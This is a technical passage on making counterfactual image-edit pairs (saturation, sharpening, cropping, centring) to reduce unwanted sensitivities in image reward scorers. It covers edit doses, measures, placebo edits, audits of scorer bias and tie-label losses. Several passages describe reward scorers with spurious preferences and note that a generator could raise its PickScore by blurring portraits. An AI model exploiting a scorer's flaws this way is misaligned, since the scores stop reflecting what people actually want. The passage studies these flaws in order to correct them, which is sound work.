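The same formula can be written as I′ = G\*I + (1 + λ)(I − G\*I). This has the form of the saturation edit, with the blurred copy in place of the grey one, and 1 + λ multiplies the detail as α multiplies the colour. At λ = −1 the result is the blurred copy, between −1 and 0 it is softer than the original, and above 0 it is sharper. A developer can soften and sharpen with one operation and matching strengths. Distortion datasets more often soften with a plain blur of varying σ and sharpen with varying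 λ, which makes the two directions hard to compare.

Sharpening exaggerates edges. Suppose an area with grey value 100 meets one with grey value 150, and the blur has σ = 1. The blurred value of the last bright pixel before the edge is about 135, so sharpening with λ = 1 adds 15 and raises it to 165. The dark pixel next to it falls to 85. The edge now has a pale line on one side and a dark line on the other, an effect known as a halo.

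*Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026) deliberately damages images by setting λ to 6 or 12 with σ = 5. At λ = 6, the two pixels in this example would have values of 288 and −38, which clip to pure white and pure black.

Sharpening also amplifies noise. If every pixel in a plain area varies independently at random, sharpening with σ = 1 and λ = 1 multiplies that variation by about 1.9. *ATune* (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, 2026) retouches photographs by predicting how 13 measured attributes should change, then adjusting a photo editor's sliders until the measurements match. It normally holds an attribute constant if the model predicts no change. However, sharpening raised the measured noise so reliably that *ATune* had to let noise vary whenever the model predicted an increase in sharpness.

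Starting from a clean picture limits the problem. Lin and colleagues selected photographs larger than 1500 by 1200 pixels and shrank them to 512 by 384, which averages away much of the camera noise and compression damage before any edit. They included lens blur and motion blur because both are common in real photographs, while Gaussian blur, which they also used, comes mostly from editing software. Pairs that use several kinds of blur are less likely to teach a scorer to ignore only one of them.

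Portraits with a shallow depth of field need separate treatment. Blurring the whole frame hardly alters a background that is already soft, so nearly all of the change is in the face. This reduces the separation between subject and background, a separation the photographer may have wanted. In *Advancing Comprehensive Aesthetic Insight with Multi-Scale Text-Guided Self-Supervised Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that this kind of background blur can make a picture more attractive, so they label their edited pictures by what changed ("blurrier", "more colourful") and not as better or worse.

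### What survives the scorer's resizing

Generated pictures are often 1024 pixels across, but many scorers work on much smaller copies. The default settings for CLIP in Bumblebee, a machine-learning library, shrink the shorter side to 224 pixels, then keep the central square. The code in PickScore's model card, in a copy hosted by PaddleNLP, loads the scorer with a CLIP model's input processor.

Shrinking an image from 1024 to 224 pixels divides every distance by 4.57. A blur with a σ of 1 pixel becomes a blur of about 0.22 pixel, and halos shrink by the same factor. A Gaussian blur reduces detail by multiplying the contrast of stripes by exp(−2π²σ²f²), where f is the number of stripe cycles per pixel. The finest stripes the small copy can hold alternate from one pixel to the next, so f = 0.5.

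| Blur in the 1024-pixel picture (σ) | Blur in the 224-pixel copy (σ) | Contrast lost in the finest stripes | Contrast lost in stripes twice as wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixel | 0.11 | 6% | 1% |
| 1 pixel | 0.22 | 21% | 6% |
| 2 pixels | 0.44 | 61% | 21% |
| 4.57 pixels | 1.00 | 99% | 71% |

A 1-pixel blur noticeably weakens only the finest stripes, which resizing already weakens. The two inputs may be so similar that the scorer learns almost nothing from the pair, even though a person can tell the full-size pictures apart. Choosing σ at the scorer's scale and multiplying it by the resizing factor fixes this. For a blur of half a pixel in the 224-pixel copy, σ has to be about 2.3 pixels in the original. Saturation edits don't have this problem, because shrinking a picture leaves its broad areas of colour intact.

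Published blur widths therefore don't carry over from one picture size to another. When the shorter side shrinks to 224 pixels, a σ of 2 pixels becomes 1.17 pixels on one of KADID-10k's 512 by 384 photographs and 0.44 on a 1024-pixel square. Goyal and colleagues use blurs of 0.9 to 3.4 pixels, which on a 1024-pixel square would shrink to 0.2 to 0.74 pixels in the scorer's input.

The resizing software also matters. Before shrinking an image, a program should average over an area that grows with the reduction. Otherwise, fine detail turns into false patterns and jagged edges, called aliasing. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) compared common image libraries and found that PIL widened its averaging filter, but OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow did not by default. Hair and glasses looked noisy and jagged in faces that PyTorch and TensorFlow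 reduced from 1024 to 299 pixels.

With such a library, even a 1-pixel blur could make a clear difference, because it removes some of the detail that would otherwise alias. But one input would be jagged and the other smooth, so the scorer would learn about a software fault rather than sharpness. Anyone making sharpness pairs should run both versions through the scorer's exact input code and compare the results. If they are nearly identical, the change in sharpness is too small.

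Parmar and colleagues also found that saving pictures as JPEGs changed the features a network extracted from them. Both versions in a pair should therefore be saved in the same lossless format, such as PNG.

### Cropping and centring

Changing the framing is harder because moving the edges of a picture changes what is in it. The cleanest way to move a subject without repainting anything is to cut two crops of equal size from a wider picture, called the master. Both crops use the master's pixels at the same scale, so the subject stays the same size.

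Suppose the master is 1536 by 1024 pixels and the subject is at x = 768, halfway across. A 1024-pixel-wide window that starts at x = 256 puts the subject at 768 − 256 = 512, in the middle of the crop. A window that starts at x = 0 puts it at 768, three quarters of the way across. In general, a window of width w that starts at s puts a subject at x a fraction (x − s)/w of the way across the crop.

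The two windows share columns 256 to 1024 of the master, but each also contains a strip that the other lacks. The off-centre window has the first 256 columns, and the centred one has columns 1024 to 1280. Moving the subject by a quarter of the frame therefore replaces a quarter of the picture. The same is true at every dose, so a shift of 5 per cent replaces 5 per cent, whichever master is used. If one strip contains a bright window and the other a blank wall, one version may deserve a higher score.

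Three precautions help:

- Choose masters whose outer strips contain little, such as sky, water or plain wall, and reject any in which a window cuts through an object.
- Use off-centre windows on both sides. In the example, a window that starts at 512 puts the subject a quarter of the way across, and over many pairs the contents of the left and right strips should balance out.
- Vary where the subject stands in the master. If it is always in the middle, the centred window is always the middle of the photographer's own composition. With the subject at x = 512, the window that starts at 0 centres it, and the window that starts at 256 does not.

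Cropping, meaning tighter framing, needs a different cut. To keep a fraction c of the width and leave the subject in the same relative position, the window should start at s = x(1 − c), and likewise for the height. For a subject at x = 700 in a 1024-pixel picture, keeping 90 per cent means starting at x = 70, which leaves the subject still 68 per cent of the way across. When the scorer resizes both versions to 224 pixels, the subject is 11 per cent larger in the crop. Taking a tenth off each dimension also removes 19 per cent of the picture's area. A crop pair therefore always changes both the subject's size and the amount of surroundings. Because people have strong preferences among crops, a developer could also screen candidates with the reward model of Sheng and colleagues, which scores each crop relative to its uncropped original, and discard those with scores far from zero.

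The scorer's own crop can undo or exaggerate these edits. For example, a scorer might shrink the shorter side of a 1536 by 1024 picture to 224 pixels and keep the central square, which discards a sixth of the width on each side. If a developer makes a pair by cropping that picture to its central 1024 by 1024 pixels, removing a third of it, the scorer receives essentially the same square from both versions. It gives them the same score, so training on the pair has no effect.

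In other cases the effect is larger than intended. A subject three quarters of the way across the wide picture ends up seven eighths of the way across the scorer's square. A subject at x = 1400 disappears, so a pair meant to change only the subject's position also changes whether the subject is visible.

OpenCLIP's *image preprocessing* page lists two alternatives to the central crop. One shrinks the image until its longer side fits and can fill the remaining space with padding. This keeps the layout but makes everything in this example a third smaller. The other squashes the image into a square, which keeps relative positions but makes people and objects thinner. Square windows avoid these problems because all three methods give the same result on them.

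### Painting new pixels instead

A generated picture usually has no wider original to crop from. The simplest solution is to generate a wide picture and cut windows from it, provided the prompt doesn't specify where things should be. Otherwise, a model has to paint part of the picture.

Outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its borders, can fill the missing strips, but only the versions that needed filling will then contain painted pixels. If the original has its subject in the middle, every off-centre window contains painted pixels and the centred one contains none, so a scorer could learn to recognise the painting model's texture. Repainting a strip of the same width in the centred version would remove most of that difference.

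Subject relocation cuts out the subject, fills the hole and pastes the subject somewhere else. Unlike cutting different windows from an image, this leaves the edges of the frame unchanged. But shadows, reflections and perspective may not fit the subject's new position, and the filled hole may show, so the method suits a bird in a clear sky better than a person standing on a wet street. Both versions should again contain the marks of editing, so the subject in the original should also be cut out and then pasted back where it was.

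Generative editing gives a model a picture and an instruction such as "move the boat to the left" and has it redraw the picture. It is the most flexible method and the hardest to control, because the model may also redraw faces, textures or lettering. *Beyond Absolute Scores* (2026) uses it for a different purpose. It starts with a picture that has a particular aesthetic weakness, has an editing model correct it, and keeps the result only if three judges agree on whether the edit made the picture better or worse. A desensitising dataset needs the opposite filter, because this one keeps the pairs in which one version is clearly better.

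Saturation and sharpness edits are easier to keep free of side effects than framing edits, because each pixel in one version corresponds to the pixel at the same position in the other. A developer can calculate how much each pixel changed, see where it clipped and correct a shift in lightness. Making the edit weaker reduces the side effects as far as desired without adding new content. A framing edit removes content and leaves some pixels at the edges with no counterpart in the other version.

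Xu found a similar division when he audited four scorers by editing the lightness of people's skin and the width of their bodies. The lightness edit altered only one colour channel within the skin area. The width edit stretched or squeezed the torso by up to 20 per cent, which unavoidably deformed the picture. Xu concluded that only the lightness edit could validly measure a scorer's bias. Cutting windows from a master does less damage than warping, because every remaining pixel is genuine. Even so, a claim that a scorer has become insensitive to centring will usually rest on weaker pairs than the same claim about saturation.

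### Choosing the doses

Most published edit strengths come from work on visible damage and are too strong for pairs whose two versions should score the same. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether image-and-text models can name a distortion and its strength, lists the settings it took from KADID-10k. The table compares these settings with those of the other sources.

| Source | Saturation factors | Blur | Sharpening (λ) |
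|---|---|---|---|
| *Refine-IQA* | YCbCr: 0 to 0.6 and 2 to 16; HSV: 0 to 0.7 and 3 to 64 | several types | 2 to 8 |
| *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* | YCrCb: 0 and 0.14; HSV: 0 and 0.28 | not compared here | 6 and 12 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.3 to 3.0 | five severity levels | none |
| Goyal and colleagues | CIELAB-style chroma multiplied or divided by 1.5 to 4.2 | σ of 0.9 to 3.4 pixels | 0.9 to 3.4 |
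| *DistortBench* | 1.2 to 5 and 1 to 9 | σ of 0.1 to 5 pixels | 1 to 12 |

Hardly any of these saturation factors lie between 0.8 and 1.25, where a rule that leaves moderate changes unscored would need most of its examples. The weakest increase in *Refine-IQA*, for instance, doubles the saturation. Liu and colleagues use the same five numbers for blur, noise and JPEG compression, so their blur levels are severity settings rather than widths in pixels.

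Copying a list of doses is also risky because the labels may be wrong. *DistortBench* labels the factors from 1 to 9 as desaturation. If they multiply the colour channels in CIELAB, as in one of Lin and colleagues' two saturation edits, a factor of 1 does nothing and a factor of 9 makes the colours much stronger. Running one pixel through the formula would catch this.

Equal steps in a setting also don't look equal. Lin and colleagues chose their five strengths by eye on a small set of pictures so that perceived quality would fall evenly, which gave blur widths of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 pixels. About 30 people then rated each distorted picture beside its original, from 5 (imperceptible) to 1 (very annoying). According to *DistortBench*, the average rating fell steadily from 4.08 at the weakest strength to 2.01 at the strongest.

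Sharpening was one of three exceptions among the 25 distortions. Its ratings were more favourable at mild to moderate strengths and fell only at stronger ones. The scale measures annoyance, so this doesn't prove that people found the sharpened pictures more beautiful, but it is a reason not to assume that the original is always the best version.

A sensible grid of saturation factors is 0.67, 0.82, 1, 1.22 and 1.5, where each factor is about 1.22 times the one before. Each factor below 1 has a counterpart above 1 that would reverse the edit, apart from clipping and rounding. The five versions of a picture form ten pairs, which differ in saturation by factors of 1.22 to 2.25. The same five numbers can serve as values of 1 + λ for sharpness. For centring, the grid should have equal shifts to the left and right. Every version should be made directly from the original, because editing an edited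 copy accumulates rounding and clipping errors.

Editing in both directions matters because a scorer may mark down any change to the original. Xu lightened and darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces by 5, 10 and 15 units. LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore tended to score the unaltered photograph above both the lighter and darker versions. If Xu had only lightened the faces, the results would have suggested that these scorers rate darker skin higher.

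Some pairs should consist of two edited versions, with saturation factors such as 0.82 and 1.22. If every pair contains an untouched original, the scorer can learn to treat edited and unedited pictures alike without becoming any less sensitive to saturation. Liu and colleagues' list of saturation factors has three values below 1 and six above. This imbalance does little harm when the labels only record which picture is more colourful, but a desensitising set built from the list would have twice as many examples of added colour as of faded colour.

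The choice of source pictures can matter as much as the dose. On faces generated by SDXL, LAION-Aesthetics appeared to clearly favour darker skin, with an asymmetry of −0.211 between the two directions. On real faces the asymmetry was much smaller and in the opposite direction, at +0.032. Xu attributes the difference to the way SDXL renders faces. Pairs made only from photographs may therefore misrepresent how a scorer rates generated pictures, so a scorer meant for training a generator needs pairs made from both photographs and generated pictures.

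### Measuring the change

The dose is a software setting, and the same setting changes some pictures more than others. A saturation factor of 1.5 greatly changes a picture of a market stall but barely affects one of a foggy harbour. Human judgement is not a reliable substitute for measuring the change. The three annotators in *DistortBench* identified the type of distortion in 84 per cent of cases on average, but its strength in only 70 per cent.

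Goyal and colleagues ran a useful selection test for such measures. They compared 33 candidates on three properties:

- Response is how consistently a measure follows its own attribute. For each of KADID-10k's 81 photographs, they calculated the rank correlation between the five strengths of a distortion and the five measured values, and then averaged over the photographs. If several distortions change the attribute, the lowest result counts.
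- Specificity is how little the measure reacts to distortions of other attributes, calculated in the same way, so a lower correlation is better.
- Stability is whether 1,000 smartphone photographs keep their order on the measure after resizing, JPEG compression or a 3 per cent crop. The lowest correlation between the old and new order counts.

Among measures that reached 0.9 on response and stability, they generally kept the one that reacted least to other attributes. The results for colour and sharpness include these:

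| Measure | Response | Reaction to other attributes | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourfulness: Hasler and Süsstrunk (chosen) | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Colourfulness: mean saturation | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Colourfulness: mean chroma | 0.94 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Sharpness: maximum local variation (chosen) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Sharpness: Laplacian variance | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Sharpness: Tenengrad | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

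For sharpness, Goyal and colleagues departed from their rule and chose maximum local variation, which looks at the largest difference between each pixel and its neighbours. Laplacian variance and Tenengrad, two standard measures of edge strength, react less to other attributes on average, but they rise with added noise as reliably as with sharpening. Maximum local variation has a correlation of only 0.22 with noise. The same exception is right for counterfactual pairs, because noise is the main side effect of sharpening.

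But a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values. A measure that rises slightly at each of five strengths gets the same perfect 1 as one that doubles each time. The 0.45 for colourfulness therefore doesn't measure how far other edits move it, which someone making pairs needs to know.

Goyal and colleagues' method also provides a suitable unit for measuring edits. For each attribute, they take the range of values in their training photographs, excluding the most extreme 1 per cent, and divide it into 100 steps. The steps are equal for most attributes, but for sharpness and noise they are equal on a logarithmic scale. A developer can then record that an edit moved colourfulness by, say, twelve steps and sharpness by one.

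They left crops out, so their 13 attributes don't include framing. The equivalent for centring is to record the subject's size and its distance from the middle as a share of the frame's width. An object detector can measure both. In the example with the wide master, the distance should be 0 in one window and 0.25 in the other, and the size should be the same in both.

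## Checking that only the intended attribute changed

An edit can change a picture's colourfulness by exactly the intended amount and still leave other traces, such as rounding errors, clipped colours or extra noise. These traces do the most harm when every training pair consists of an untouched picture and an edited copy, because the scorer can then learn to detect editing instead of ignoring colourfulness.

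### The edited-versus-original cue

In the lake example, the score rose by 0.69 points for every 0.1 of saturation. Suppose a developer adds pairs in which the original has a saturation factor of 1.0 and the copy 1.2, and trains the scorer to rate both equally. Before this training, the copy scores 1.39 points higher. The scorer could close the gap by giving saturation no weight, as the developer intends, or by keeping that weight and deducting 1.39 points from any picture with traces of editing. Both solutions fit the training pairs equally well. But a generator produces strong colours directly, without traces of editing, so a scorer that had only learned to mark down edits would still reward it for oversaturating.

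Adding faded copies exposes the problem. A copy at 0.8 would lose 1.39 points for its weaker colour and another 1.39 for its traces of editing, leaving it 2.77 points behind the original. If raising and lowering saturation leave the same traces, a simple scorer like this can tie the vivid and faded copies with the original only if it gives no weight to either saturation or editing. A pair of edited copies, at 0.8 and 1.2, is simpler still because the traces cancel and only saturation differs.

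CLIP-based scorers can probably detect such traces. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of 47 image models. With models that, like CLIP, match images to captions, the classifiers could identify a picture's JPEG setting, sharpening level or amount of resizing with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Guessing would give 17 per cent for the six JPEG settings and 33 per cent for the three levels of sharpening or resizing.

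Whether a model comes to rely on a processing trace depends on its training data. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave each object category its own JPEG setting and varied how often its photographs used that setting. When the settings were unrelated to the categories, they could be predicted from the trained network's embeddings at close to chance. As the link grew stronger, the settings became easier to predict, and the network eventually became worse at recognising objects in ordinary photographs. It also picked up more traces of other processing, such as resizing. Saving both versions as PNGs is therefore only a partial safeguard, because a model can rely on other traces instead.

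### Editing both versions

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed the value of editing both versions in their work on reward models for text. To measure how one attribute affects a score, they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each text and change only that attribute, but it tended to tidy up the text as well. So they compared the rewrite with a second rewrite, which restored the attribute but kept the tidying.

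In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much beginning with a vowel affected the score. The true effect should be close to zero. One misspelt review scored −7.6. Its first rewrite began with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6. A second rewrite, which began with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that beginning with a vowel lowers the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero.

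This correction assumes that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the edit, and that they add to the attribute's effect on the score without interacting with it. Pixel edits can violate the first assumption, since only increasing saturation clips colours and only sharpening amplifies noise. The two versions in a pair can therefore have different side effects even when they were edited by equal amounts in opposite directions.

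For saturation and sharpness, using a pair of settings such as 0.82 and 1.22 already puts both versions through the edit. A generative edit needs a second pass to do the same. If a model moves a boat to the left, it should then redraw the result with the boat back in its original place, and the pair should consist of the two redrawn pictures.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit is similar in size to the counterfactual edit but leaves the attribute under study unchanged, so it shows how editing itself affects the score. The mildest version is a sham edit, which processes the picture without any intended change.

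Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, audited five multimodal models that rate how well an image editor has followed an instruction. Multiplying the saturation by 1.2 changed Gemini 3.5's ratings by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, but a sham edit, saving the pictures as high-quality JPEGs, changed them by 1.5 to 1.8 points. For all five models, the effect of saturation on the size of the ratings was no larger than their noise. Much of that noise is random variation in the models' answers, which doesn't occur in a scorer that always gives the same picture the same score. The sham edit is still useful for such a scorer, because any change in the score must come from the processing.

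A placebo edit can also alter part of the picture that shouldn't matter. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, Mohammad and Younis (2026) erased objects from photographs with an inpainting model and asked vision-language models whether the objects were there. In two models, placebo edits shifted the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did, so most of the response was to the missing object rather than to the inpainting.

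### The audit of four scorers

Xu's audit of LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 shows how much editing an image can change its score. The audit used 210 real faces and 54 faces generated by SDXL, which covered six skin tones in three scenes. Xu scored each face at seven levels of skin lightness, including the original, for a total of 1,470 pictures of real faces and 378 of generated ones. Xu used the prompt "a photo" for every scorer that needs one.

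For each face, Xu subtracted the original's score from the scores of its altered copies. The fidelity index measures how much the score falls on both sides of the original, with positive values indicating a fall. The asymmetry measures any remaining difference between the two directions, and is negative when darker skin scores higher. A dagger marks results that are not clearly different from zero.

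| Scorer | Fidelity index, real faces | Fidelity index, generated faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Asymmetry, generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | +0.074 | −0.005† | +0.032 | −0.211 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.256 | −0.008† | −0.051† |
| ImageReward | +0.012† | −0.019† | +0.016† | +0.014† |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | +0.0013 | +0.0022 | −0.0027 |

On real faces, only LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore clearly penalised changes in both directions. ImageReward showed no clear penalty, and HPSv2 hardly responded.

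Xu made three placebo edits to the same 210 photographs to test whether the penalty was specific to skin. The first applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. The second rotated all hues by 10, 20 or 30 degrees in either direction. The third softened the picture, either with a Gaussian blur or by shrinking and then enlarging it. The table gives the fidelity index for each edit.

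| Scorer | Skin lightness | Background lightness | Hue | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | +0.074 | +0.060 | +0.032 | +0.436 |
| PickScore | +0.088 | +0.108 | +0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | +0.012† | +0.010† | −0.040 | +0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

Changing the lightness of the background lowered LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore scores about as much as changing the lightness of the skin. Xu concludes that these two models score images higher when they stay closer to the original. But the effect depends heavily on the edit. Blur lowered LAION-Aesthetics scores about six times as much as a change in skin lightness did, while strong blur raised PickScore scores, so a generator could raise its PickScore by blurring portraits. Blur lowered ImageReward scores, but changes of hue raised them. No single "editing penalty" can therefore be subtracted from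 every result, and a useful placebo has to resemble the edit it controls for.

Xu treats HPSv2 as practically insensitive because its figures are small, but the indices appear to be in each scorer's own units, and HPSv2 scores vary little between pictures. Mannering and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.009 to 0.018 on the later HPSv2.1 for three sets of generated faces. If HPSv2 has a similar spread, the effect of skin lightness is tiny, but the reward for blur is about one standard deviation.

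The audit also had no human ratings of the altered faces, so we can't tell how much of the scorers' penalty for the edits is a fault. People might dislike some of the edits too, since photographers usually choose a suitable exposure, and lightening a face without its surroundings can look wrong.

### Real and generated pictures

The difference between real and generated faces grew when Xu simulated choosing the best of four versions. With generated faces, LAION-Aesthetics made the selected skin tone 26 degrees darker on a dermatological scale, or about one of the six standard skin types. With real faces, the selected tone was 0.2 degrees lighter, which is not clearly different from zero. HPSv2 made the selected tone 14 degrees darker with generated faces and 4 degrees lighter with real ones, so even its small score differences could affect selection.

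Four of the twelve comparisons (a fidelity index, an asymmetry and a selection effect for each of four scorers) clearly changed direction, and three of those four involved HPSv2. PickScore's clear effects kept their direction on real faces but became weaker.

Xu's explanation is that SDXL renders different skin tones with different lighting and composition. This can explain differences between faces, but it less easily explains differences between a face and its own altered copy. Alternatively, SDXL's faces may start out lighter than the ones LAION-Aesthetics scores highest, so that darkening them raises their scores.

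### Recording the side effects

Xu also recorded an artefact measure for each edit. For skin lightness, it was the share of skin pixels pushed outside the displayable range, which was zero at every dose. For body width, which Xu varied in 54 generated pictures by stretching or squeezing the torso, it was the largest sideways displacement as a share of the picture's width. Xu then fitted

score = α + β × attribute + γ × artefact,

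where α is the picture's baseline, β is the effect of the attribute and γ is the effect of the artefact.

Before this adjustment, LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and ImageReward all appeared to give higher scores to the original body width. After it, only PickScore still responded clearly to width, whereas displacement lowered all four scorers' scores. The apparent preference for the original width was largely a penalty for distorted pictures. But the adjustment can't show that the scorers are insensitive to body width, because the measure of width barely responded to the stretching (R² = 0.02, where 1 would mean that the amount of stretching fully predicted the measured width).

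A regression can separate the effects of an attribute and an artefact only if the two don't rise and fall together. Displacement grows whether the body becomes wider or narrower, so its effect can be separated from that of width. Clipping grows only as saturation increases, so it would be hard to tell from a regression whether the reward model penalises clipped colours or vivid ones. Removing clipped pairs is therefore safer than adjusting for clipping.

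### Three conditions for a clean edit

Xu draws three conditions from the contrast between skin and body edits. The edit must leave the composition unchanged, it must be reversible and produce few artefacts, and a continuous measure must track the attribute reliably. Skin lightness meets all three conditions, while body width meets none. Measured skin tone rose with the dose in about 98 per cent of cases, and in real faces the dose explained 79 per cent of the variation in skin tone. Xu argues that an attribute that fails any condition can still reveal how a scorer reacts to disturbance, but can't be used to measure bias validly.

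The audit did not test saturation, sharpness, cropping or centring. The verdicts below come from applying the audit's conditions to the edits described in the previous section.

| Attribute | Composition unchanged? | Reversible, with few artefacts? | Reliable measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | yes | yes, if nothing clips | yes, colourfulness |
| Sharpness | yes | only at mild doses | yes, if noise is checked too |
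| Cropping | no, surroundings disappear and the subject grows | no distortion, but only the original can restore what was lost | yes, share of the width kept |
| Centring | partly, because the edge strips differ | yes, when both windows come from one master | yes, distance from the middle |

Saturation is the closest match to skin lightness, especially with the CIELAB edit. Mild sharpening or softening is nearly as close, but a strong blur destroys detail that no later edit can recover.

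Cropping fails the first condition by definition, so a scorer's response to a crop can't be attributed to tighter framing alone. Centring partly meets it, because the edge strips balance out, but only over many pairs. Centring pairs can therefore support a claim about the scorer's average response, but not about its response to any single pair. Meeting all three conditions doesn't show that people find the two versions equally good, so even a saturation pair that meets them can have the wrong label.

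### When a generative edit improves the picture

A generative edit can change the quality of a picture along with the intended attribute. Mannering and colleagues edited faces with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a face as numbers and redraws it after some of those numbers change. They edited 100 faces, changing each of 40 attributes at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 pictures. They warn that the model may redraw some attributes better than others because its training data contained more examples of them. If that data contained mostly attractive faces, making a face more attractive could also make the picture cleaner, and a scorer might rate the picture higher because it is cleaner.

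Real photographs provide a control because no model has redrawn them. Mannering and colleagues compared HPSv3's scores with people's attractiveness labels in two photograph collections. They focused on HPSv3 because its training data included real images. The correlation was 0.35 in both collections, compared with 0.52 for the edited faces. Editing artefacts are therefore unlikely to explain all of the bias. The difference between the correlations doesn't show how much they explain, because the comparisons used different pictures and different measures of attractiveness. Photographs have their own weakness, since attractive people may also appear in more flattering light or more professional portraits.

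There is also some evidence that the "attractive" face edits did not simply make the pictures crisper. LAION-Aesthetics heavily penalised blur in Xu's audit, so it should have strongly favoured crisper pictures. But its correlation with the "attractive" edits was no more than 0.31 in either direction, compared with 0.64 for PickScore.

The same control would work for centring pairs made by a generative editor. A developer could compare how the scorer responds to those pairs with how it responds to pairs of windows cut from real photographs. If the scorer responds only to the redrawn pictures, the editor is a more likely cause than the centring.

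### A checking procedure

Automatic measures should come first because they take little effort to run. For each pair, a developer can record the change in the target attribute, the changes in lightness, sharpness and noise, and the share of clipped pixels. Sham edits give a sensible baseline for the unwanted changes. For local edits, such as moving a subject, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses a mask of the area meant to change. A pair passes if there is enough change inside the mask and little outside it, judged by colour, edges and structural similarity (SSIM), a standard measure of how well local patterns match.

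Another automatic test, following Ramos and colleagues' method, is to train a linear classifier on the scorer's own embeddings to distinguish sham-edited pictures from untouched ones. If the classifier's accuracy on new pictures is well above 50 per cent, pairs that mix edited and untouched pictures are risky.

Pairs that pass still need a content check, because the similarity value can be high even when an object is missing from one picture. Huang and colleagues report SSIM but don't use it to filter pictures. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare the two pictures side by side and list the differences in words instead of giving a single score. A developer can then reject pairs whose lists include a changed face, a lost object or altered lettering.

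The checking model also needs testing. Huang and colleagues gave their checkers sham edits, which should pass, and deliberately damaged edits, which should fail. GPT-4o-mini passed nearly all the sham edits and caught most of the blurred ones, but it missed almost every case where they had undone the requested edit. Gemini 3.5 caught most of the completely undone edits. For desensitising pairs, the deliberately damaged edits should include a removed litter bin, a slightly redrawn face and a subject cut off at the edge.

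The last check is a human audit of a random sample. Huang and colleagues showed annotators 30 examples of each visual change and asked whether it had affected the underlying edit ("no", "slightly" or "yes"). In part of the sample, they hid the type of change and mixed in sham edits. For one change, a magnified inset placed in the corner, the result depended on whether "slightly" counted as a failure. Only 2 of its 30 examples received a "yes", but 11 received either "yes" or "slightly". None of the sham edits received either answer. For pairs meant to be equivalent, "slightly" should count as a failure.

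Several people should judge each pair without knowing which version has more of the attribute. They should also say which version they prefer, with "no preference" as an option. The developer should keep every answer, not only the majority result.

Thirty examples are enough to reveal a common fault but not a rare one. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be almost 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. With 300 examples and no failures, the upper limit falls to 1 per cent. False accepts, pairs that pass although their content or true quality has changed, remain a risk because they teach the scorer to ignore something people care about.

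The sample should cover every dose and the main kinds of scene, but a developer should be wary of singling out the worst group after seeing the results. When Xu compared seven population groups, the largest difference for LAION-Aesthetics looked significant (p = 0.014), but it was the most extreme of 21 possible comparisons, and a test of all the groups together found no reliable difference. A fresh sample from the suspect group can show whether the difference is real. If people still prefer one version at a dose of 1.5 but have no preference at 1.22, the developer should remove the stronger pairs for that kind of scene and keep the milder ones.

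## Turning pairs into a training signal: labels and losses

A pair that passes these checks changes the scorer only once a developer gives it a label or adds a term for it to the loss. The options differ in what they teach and in how they fail, which an invented example can show. A well composed photograph and a badly composed one each come in a muted version (saturation factor 0.82) and a vivid version (1.22). Raters preferred the well composed photograph. A biased scorer gives these scores:

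| | Muted | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Well composed | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Badly composed | 0.4 | 1.6 |

In this scorer, good composition adds 0.6 points and high saturation adds 1.2. Training should shrink the saturation weight and leave the composition weight unchanged.

### Tie labels

A tie label means that neither version of a picture is better. The Bradley–Terry loss has no place for that answer, so the developer enters the pair twice at half weight, once with each version as the winner. If d is the vivid version's score minus the muted version's, the loss is

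L(d) = −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d).

The slope of −log σ(d) is σ(d) − 1 and the slope of −log σ(−d) is σ(d), so the slope of their average is σ(d) − ½. This is positive when the vivid version scores higher, negative when the muted one does, and zero only at d = 0, so training moves the difference toward zero. The minimum loss is log 2, about 0.69, and near d = 0 the loss is roughly log 2 + d²/8. For large differences the slope levels off at ½ in magnitude.

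In the example, the scores of the two versions of the well-composed photograph differ by d = 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.86 and a slope of 0.27. One training step of size 1 therefore lowers the saturation weight from 1.2 to 0.93. The composition weight doesn't change, because both versions have the same composition.

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) get the same average effect by labelling either version the winner at random, with equal probability, so existing training code needs no changes. The choice must be random because always picking the muted version would teach a preference for muted pictures.

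Their analysis, which concerns language models trained with DPO, also explains why collecting more human ratings doesn't remove a shortcut. Winners may have more of the attribute on average, or the attribute may accompany real quality, so that training credits the attribute with part of the effect of quality. In either case, more pairs of the same kind only make the estimate of the biased weight more precise. In the lake example, the more saturated picture wins 80 per cent of the time whether there are 100 pairs or a million.

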